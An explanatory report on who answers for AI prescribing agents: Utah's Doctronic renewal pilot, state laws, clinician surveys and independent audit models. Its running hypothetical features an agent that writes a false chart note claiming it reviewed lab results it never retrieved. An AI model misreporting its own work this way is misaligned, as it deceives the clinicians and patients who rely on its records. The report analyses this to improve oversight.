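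Patients have sued Cigna, and no court has yet decided who is right. In 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits but allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides then proposed to keep filing arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

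Even if Cigna is right that its process involves no AI, a clinic could create the same problem by giving a physician a queue of an agent's drafts and a button that approves 50 at once. ProPublica could report how many cases each director handled because Cigna kept monthly scorecards, but for a renewal, the clinic would need to log more than the approval. It would also need to record what was on the screen, which results the physician opened and how long the review took.

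### Laws that require a human decision

Some states require a licensed person to make certain decisions. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely partly on a California statute that they read as requiring physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies this principle to AI. Under the Act, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

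Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. Senate Bill 815 prohibits automated systems from making any part of an insurer's decision to refuse care as unnecessary or inappropriate. Senate Bill 1188 allows clinicians to use AI to help with a diagnosis or recommend treatment, but they must review the records it creates, to a standard set by the state medical board, and tell patients that they use it.

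Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates, and remains responsible for it.

These laws would do little about the lisinopril renewal. The insurance rules cover denials of care, but the agent wrongly approved a prescription. The Illinois law covers therapy. The Texas rule for clinicians comes closest, because it could cover an agent that recommends continuing a drug. But a physician could read the agent's note, approve it in a minute and plausibly claim to have reviewed the record. California's law is more demanding because it lists what the reviewer must consider, but none of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires proof that the reviewer opened the chart.

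### Blame without control

If the patient is harmed after a physician approves the renewal, the complaint will probably start with the physician, whose name is on the order. Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

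A hospital could reply that nobody forces physicians to sign, so a physician who can't see the laboratory results should refuse to approve the renewal, and one who approves it anyway has made a choice. That is fair if physicians can realistically refuse, but much less fair if the clinic designed the screen, set the pace of 60 an hour and treats every refusal as a delay. Blaming the physician may also leave the agent's faulty laboratory query in place, to affect the next patient.

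Sarangi and Datta suggest dividing responsibility by how much control each party has over the risk. Clinicians would answer for judgements they were realistically equipped to make, hospitals for choosing, staffing and monitoring the system, and developers for design defects and misleading claims. In the lisinopril case, the clinic and the vendor would then bear most of the responsibility, unless the physician had the potassium result on the screen and ignored it.

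Clinicians expect to remain responsible for work they delegate to an agent. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany and named one of their themes "delegating action without delegating responsibility". One physician said that if something went wrong, "in the end it's still me who is responsible", even if the system had made the decision. A nurse pointed out that patients would bring their complaints to the staff, not to the AI.

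The interviewees also doubted that agents would save as much work as promised, because somebody would have to check what the agents had done. Another nurse worried that people would "stop questioning the system because it usually works". The interviewees wanted training, a way to intervene, and clear rules about which actions need approval. Most were describing expectations rather than experience, so the study is better evidence of clinicians' concerns than of how often these problems occur.

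LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, add survey data from 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. They argue that an autonomous prescriber should pass a case to a clinician when its confidence is low, explain what kind of uncertainty it has, and record its reasoning for each decision. Its confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that when it reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right about 90 per cent of the time.

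Most respondents (67.4 per cent) would not permit AI agents to prescribe without such a mechanism. Few supported letting agents prescribe without a clinician's approval for any purpose. Only 23.5 per cent supported the most popular use, refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

Survey respondents also judged who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug an agent had prescribed. In all four scenarios, they assigned more responsibility to organisations, such as the developer and the health system, than to the clinician and the patient. The difference was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the agent's uncertainty. This is plausible, but clinicians who learned the agent's confidence also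 reviewed the case, so the survey can't separate the effect of seeing the uncertainty from the effect of the review. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and all were judging hypothetical cases in which they had an obvious interest.

LaRocco and colleagues accept that an agent meeting their requirements would be closer to a supervised tool than to an autonomous prescriber. Such an agent might still not have stopped the lisinopril renewal. Nothing the agent had retrieved suggested a problem, so it could easily have been confident enough to send the prescription without asking anyone.

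## What has Utah's prescription renewal pilot shown?

Utah is testing whether an AI agent can renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. In a pilot that began in January 2026, a system built by the company Doctronic interviews patients who want a refill and decides whether to renew the drug. A physician checks its decisions at first, but the system is eventually meant to send prescriptions to pharmacies by itself. Lisinopril is one of the drugs it can renew, so the pilot closely resembles the hypothetical case.

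### The agreement

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can't do this without the agency that regulates the industry, which for Doctronic was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All three parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to a year.

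The agreement lets the system authorise a renewal directly with a Utah pharmacist, and the licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also promises not to pursue the licensed prescriber named on the renewal for unprofessional conduct if they only lent their name and didn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. The prescriber's name on a renewal is therefore no evidence that they reviewed the case.

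Patients keep their right to sue. However, the agreement also exempts the system from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers create and maintain medical records and make them available to the patient. That is a strange exemption for an experiment meant to produce evidence. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises to log "every decision point" and make the log available for review. But the proposal doesn't list the fields in the log, set a retention period or require anyone outside the company to hold a copy.

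Utah can't waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system in a later pilot is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. These questions have little practical effect for now because the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

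The original drug list has 192 entries, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and birth control pills. It leaves out controlled substances and injectables. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, fall outside guidelines or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists, who see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also refer it to a physician. Managed Healthcare Executive reports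 that the patient's own doctor gets no alert, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts history.

In the lisinopril case, the patient could truthfully answer that they had a blood test three weeks ago. The original agreement doesn't require the system to obtain the result, so the system could renew the drug even with a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L on file elsewhere. It could then write an accurate note that the patient reported recent tests. An investigator would find no false statement in that note, unlike in the hypothetical chart.

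Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Doctronic also reports complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, and supplies excerpts from a random sample of cases with identifying details removed.

### The 250-patient threshold

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

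The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients overall. It refers to the "first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug classes. Published accounts disagree about this threshold, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts it at 250 renewals for each class of drug.

The drug list has nine classes, so a threshold of 250 for each class would have required at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Instead, 250 patients are spread over 192 entries, an average of little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several. Physicians will probably review many renewals of lisinopril because it is common, but they may never review some of the rarer drugs before the system starts renewing them on its own.

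Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement names measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

### First results

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In 97 per cent of them, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate.

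Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases. Based on the size of the first phase, there were probably a few hundred at most, unless many patients renewed several drugs. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommendations, the margin of error on the 91 per cent figure would be about six percentage points.

The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second review could raise it but not lower it. If the first physician approved a renewal, the review ended. If the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and an approval from either one counted.

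Out of every 100 recommendations, first reviewers questioned nine, and second reviewers approved six of those nine. Nobody knows how second reviewers would have judged the other 91. Suppose they were as strict as the first reviewers and would also have questioned nine of the 100. They questioned three of the nine that first reviewers had questioned, so they would have questioned six of the other 91. The first row of this table is hypothetical, and the second comes from the published percentages.

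| | Second physician approves | Second physician questions |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85 | 6 |
| First physician questions | 6 | 3 |

At least one physician approves 97 of these renewals, but both approve only 85. If second reviewers would have approved everything the first approved, the number approved by both would be 91. In the published data, one physician agreed with the system 91 per cent of the time, but the rate at which two would agree is unknown.

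Utah attributes the disagreements to ordinary differences between physicians. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This may well be true, and in the table the two physicians agree in 88 of 100 cases. But second reviews of disputed cases alone can't establish it, because they leave out all the cases in which the first physician saw no problem.

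The system escalated the other 28 per cent of requests to a physician, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Reviewers agreed with 69 per cent of the clinical escalations and called the other 31 per cent overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Such a change might spare patients a needless wait, but the 91 per cent figure would then describe an earlier version of the system.

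About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as nonexistent, minor or minor to moderate. This is reassuring about the most obvious dangers, but physicians were approving every renewal, and a patient with high potassium may feel nothing for weeks. A short period without reports is therefore weak evidence of what would happen without the physicians. The office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions, and it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits either.

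### Outcomes and reasons

The agreement calls for reviewers to assess the final decision, the accuracy of the medication history, the check for drug interactions and the "quality of symptom assessment and clinical reasoning". The headline results, however, measure whether a physician would also have renewed the drug.

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system had not gathered the potassium result, two careful physicians could both approve the lisinopril renewal, and the case would count as a success in both the 91 and the 97 per cent. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they were reviewing decisions the system had already made, which risks automation bias. Having outside physicians decide from the patient's answers alone, before seeing the recommendation, would reduce both problems.

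None of the published results test why the system renewed a drug, and physicians who read its transcripts can judge only whether the reasoning is plausible. The state could find out more by running counterfactual tests on pairs of simulated patients. For instance, both patients might ask to renew lisinopril, which can raise potassium, but only one would mention that a doctor had called about a high potassium result. If the system renewed the drug for both, officials would learn that the warning hadn't changed its decision, without putting anyone at risk.

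The evidence from before the launch has a similar gap. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the treatment plan from Doctronic's system matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, but the top diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study, which covered new complaints rather than renewals. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in JAMA Health Forum that credited the state with meaningful guardrails but pointed to limited evidence before launch and unresolved questions of accountability.

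A third party red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The AI office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. This kind of test is useful against a patient who lies to obtain drugs, but it is less relevant to the lisinopril patient, who answers every question honestly.

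The state has also begun an independent evaluation, which includes third-party validation of the data Doctronic reports. Validation could confirm that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations, but determining whether they were right to agree would require the patients' full records.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board advises the licensing division on physicians, but it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, including checks for side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

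The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They promised to involve the board more and pointed out that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting.

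The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since a physician still had to approve every renewal, but it answers the board's underlying objection much less well, because the purpose of the pilot is to remove that approval. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, acknowledged the physician review in the current phase but opposed letting an AI system approve renewals independently, "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability". It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

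Relations between the AI office and the board seem to have improved since then. They set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### Access to health records

The board's concern about reassessment depends partly on what patient information the system can access. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not recent laboratory results, blood pressure trends or notes from other doctors. It also acknowledged that the missing information matters most for chronic conditions, which are the conditions the pilot covers.

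The office considered three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The middle option, which the office chose, would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and record the reason if a patient declined. The third would change nothing.

The office's best argument is that ordinary practice is often no better. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records without reaching the prescriber. The office also worried about access, since by one estimate 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the strictest option would have offered those patients a free appointment instead, so it would have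 excluded only people who also declined the appointment.

The office's other main argument was that access to records is less important because the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is harder to accept because the list includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which can both raise potassium, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself describes a kidney test as relevant.

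Elsewhere in the memorandum, the office proposes tighter rules for several drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would need current laboratory values on file and regular visits to a physician. For the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, Doctronic would need a basic metabolic panel within 30 days of the first refill. That panel measures potassium, so the same requirement would have caught the potassium level of 5.9 in the lisinopril case, but the office did not propose it for lisinopril.

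The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals under the pilot. The slides for the medical board list improvements to the pilot, including clearer terms on liability, better access to health records and the removal of one drug, so the state appears to have acted on much of the memorandum.

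### Later pilots

Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the supervised first phase, so its published results provide no direct evidence of how it performs when nobody approves its renewals.

Utah has also approved other pilots. Legion Health's system renews some psychiatric drugs and must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Nolla Health's system, unlike Doctronic's, issues first prescriptions, but only to adults and only for topical acne treatments. In all three pilots, a physician approves prescriptions at first, and later only a sample is reviewed.

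| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
| Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly |

One improvement in Legion's terms over Doctronic's is a pass mark. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of Legion's decisions in the first stage and more than 99 per cent in the second. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both miss the first mark, though the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way. A pass mark makes it harder for officials to approve a company without proper scrutiny, but it also gives reviewers a reason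 to agree with the system if the company pays them.

Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, based on photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data. These limits resemble Decision2Care's fixed menus. The wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than the wrong heart drug. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. Its pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

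Two more pilots had approval but had not begun by early October 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology reported. August AI would renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. All three newest pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Utah announced the new pilots together with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

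## Who could audit these agents independently?

The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals in Utah worked for Doctronic. They may have judged every case honestly, but a patient or a court would have good reason to want an outside review. In an independent audit, the examiner neither built nor deployed the system and does not profit from the result. Accountants have audited companies for generations, and their rules are a good guide to what independence requires and how it can fail.

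### The financial audit

A company listed on a US stock exchange prepares its own accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. A committee of the company's board appoints the firm, and the company pays it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator that Congress created in 2002, sets the rules for these audits. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires auditors to be independent "in fact and in appearance". Even an honest auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. A physician on Doctronic's payroll would probably fail it too.

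The audit ends with an opinion on whether the accounts, taken as a whole, are fair in all material respects. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" of this, which the standard defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must either resign or decline to give an opinion.

An audit opinion covers a company's financial statements "taken as a whole," which limits how far this model can help the lisinopril patient. A company can get a clean opinion despite one wrong invoice, because one invoice rarely matters to investors. But one wrong renewal can seriously harm a patient without changing an opinion about 100,000 renewals.

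The rules on working papers, the auditor's own record of the audit, transfer better. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to tell from the papers who did what, when they did it, and what they found. The papers must include evidence that contradicts the conclusion. The firm must keep them for seven years and may add to them but not delete anything. If the papers don't show that somebody did a check, an oral explanation alone doesn't prove it. By that standard, "recent labs reviewed" would not prove that a review took place without a laboratory query in the log.

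The PCAOB also inspects the auditors, the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years, and publishes the results. It initially withholds criticisms of a firm's quality control, but it has published some that firms did not address satisfactorily within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, the 2025 figures were 34 and 33 per cent. A serious deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still be right, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

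In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions the sudden improvement. He calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that one of the two bodies removed some of the inspectors' findings, but concedes that this is speculation because the process is confidential. If he is right, the usefulness of inspecting auditors depends on the inspector's independence.

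### Auditors paid by their clients

The best-known weakness of this model is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for future work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Some audits cost less than the measurements alone would have. An independent agency repeated the measurements at a sample of plants and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' reports had falsely put pollution below the legal limit.

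The researchers randomly selected half of the 473 plants in the experiment, randomly assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. A second team made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False passes fell by 80 per cent, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the old arrangement was at fault, not just a few dishonest auditors.

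Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say which mattered most. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than repeating a clinical judgement. But much of the design would suit prescribing agents. A state could assign the auditor, pay for the audit from a levy on vendors, and have other physicians re-examine a fifth of the cases. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider similar ways to pay for audits of leading AI companies, including payment by insurers. They don't recommend one because there is so little evidence, but they recommend a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work from such a system.

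### Levels of access

An independent auditor also needs access to evidence. The table shows what the auditor could learn about the lisinopril renewal at three levels of access, assuming the auditor can also see the patient's laboratory results.

| Access | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the prescription and chart note | The potassium was 5.9 mmol/L, so the renewal was questionable | Whether the agent looked at the result |
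| Action logs and prompts | The agent never requested the result, and the note is false | Why the agent didn't request it |
| Model internals and training records | Whether training rewarded quick approvals, for example | Whether that caused this particular renewal |

An auditor would gain the most from access to the logs and prompts, which they would also need for counterfactual tests. With access to the model's internals, the auditor might be able to explain a pattern across many renewals, but not yet an individual case.

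Deeper access is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of whole AI companies and give very rough estimates of their cost. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system from outside, for $300,000 to $600,000, and take most of the company's statements at face value. The next level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests and interview its staff, which can expose carelessness or selectively chosen results but probably not a determined fraud. The top two levels, which were not yet feasible in January 2026, involve continuous monitoring and could cost several million dollars a year.

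An auditor may also need records from three organisations to check one renewal. The clinic has the chart, the vendor may have the prompt and the log, and the developer of the underlying model has the training records. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor could find nothing wrong with the model and miss a broken connection between the clinic and the laboratory system. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, since a new prompt could make last month's findings obsolete.

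### Trade secrets, privacy and privilege

A vendor whose prompts and training methods are trade secrets can restrict what an auditor publishes about them, but should still let the auditor see them. Financial auditors routinely read confidential documents. An auditor can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take no copies. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of a safety document from Anthropic and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

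Patient privacy is harder to reconcile with independence. HIPAA lets a clinic share charts with a contractor that audits its work, but it requires a written agreement and generally limits sharing to what the task requires. Government agencies that oversee health care can also obtain records. Anyone else usually needs the patient's authorisation or must use records without identifying details. The easiest legal way for an auditor to see the charts is therefore to work for the clinic, which recreates the conflict of interest in Gujarat. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and requiring the clinic to sign the agreement.

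Hospitals also investigate mistakes through peer review, in which a committee of physicians examines a colleague's care. Most US states keep these proceedings out of malpractice suits so that physicians will speak frankly. If a hospital put an audit of its agent through such a committee, the patient's lawyer might never see the findings. This protection doesn't normally cover records that exist independently of the review, such as the patient's chart. The agent's action log should count as such a record, although a hospital might argue otherwise.

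The argument that confidentiality encourages frankness is weaker here, because the threat of a lawsuit won't make software disclose less. But it could still silence the engineer who wrote the prompt or the medical director who approved the protocol. A sensible compromise would keep the committee's discussion private but have the auditor report the facts, including the log and any test results, in a separate document that the patient can obtain.

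### Accreditors and government evaluators

The Joint Commission, which already inspects and accredits American hospitals, is the most obvious candidate to organise such audits in them. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). Their guidance that September recommended that hospitals validate AI tools locally and monitor them (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

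In 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification for hospitals and health systems. It recognises good governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Applicants don't need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

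A patient could easily misread that certificate. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the programme does not evaluate or certify individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore run the lisinopril agent if it had a sound policy and an oversight committee. Good governance might make someone more likely to notice the missing laboratory query, but nobody would have checked for it. URAC, another accreditor, was preparing its own AI accreditation in 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025).

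An accreditor that tested the agents themselves would still have to decide what counts as passing. Financial auditors can compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, but medicine has no equivalent for AI. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answered, "We don't know" (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026).

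Government evaluators know more about advanced models but have little to do with clinics. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far less. Developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and most tests concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither institute can order a clinic to hand over its logs. Courts and medical boards can, but usually only after someone has sued or complained.

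### Illinois's SB 315

The US state of Illinois has made annual independent audits of AI developers compulsory through SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that this requirement goes further than similar laws in California and New York.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check its compliance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may forbid copying or require the auditor to read it at the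 developer's offices. The lead auditor must sign the report, so a named person again vouches for the work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

This improves on voluntary testing, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act creates no body to inspect the auditors' work. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which Brundage and colleagues describe as barely developed for AI.

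The Act would not help the lisinopril patient in any case. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes control. A careless renewal involves none of these, even if the same fault affected hundreds of patients. The audit also examines whether the developer of the underlying model complied with its safety framework, which it could do even if the model renewed the wrong drugs. The missing potassium check was probably the fault of the clinic or the company that built the agent on that model.

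### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model shows what outsiders can achieve without any such law. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of health records software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually score such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

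Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of more than 900,000, and found an AUC of 0.65. One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion.

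In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. They say the new version addressed earlier criticisms of the model's methods, so outside testing probably contributed to the improvement, though Epic might have rebuilt the model anyway.

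Even with the new version, when the alarm was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The scores also depend on which patients the testers count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The model could not make reliable predictions for those patients, so a hospital that looked only at the headline score would overestimate how well the model protects its patients.

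Outside testing was also slow to affect patient care. Nobody could force organisations to replace the original model, and Epic told the researchers that more than 100 still used it in August 2025, nearly three years after its replacement came out.

By a strict definition, these tests weren't fully independent either, since many of the researchers worked at hospitals that used the model. But they could publish a bad result, and they could measure the model's average accuracy without seeing inside it because they had its scores and knew which of their patients later developed sepsis. A prescribing agent is harder to test this way because a patient who collapses at home a month after the agent renews a prescription may never appear in the vendor's data.

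### An audit opinion on a prescribing agent

Suppose an auditor chosen by the state has the logs, the prompts and the patients' charts, and finds no serious problems. An honest opinion might read:

> We compared every chart note that version 4.2 of the agent wrote between January and June with its action log. In our opinion, the notes fairly describe, in all material respects, which records the agent retrieved. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,000 renewals and found no serious errors, which is consistent with a true rate of serious errors of up to 0.3 per cent. We express no opinion on why the agent renewed any particular prescription, or on any other version.

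The auditor could not honestly add that the agent's reasoning was sound or that every renewal was safe. The phrase "in all material respects" needs a stricter meaning here than in accounting, where small errors are acceptable if they wouldn't mislead investors. An auditor who found the false lisinopril note should report it even if the other 99,999 notes were accurate.

A patient who has already been harmed needs a report on their own case rather than an opinion on six months of renewals. In that report, the auditor could state definitely that the note was false and that the clinic's protocol had allowed the renewal.

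## Should an AI system be licensed, and what would the licence cover?

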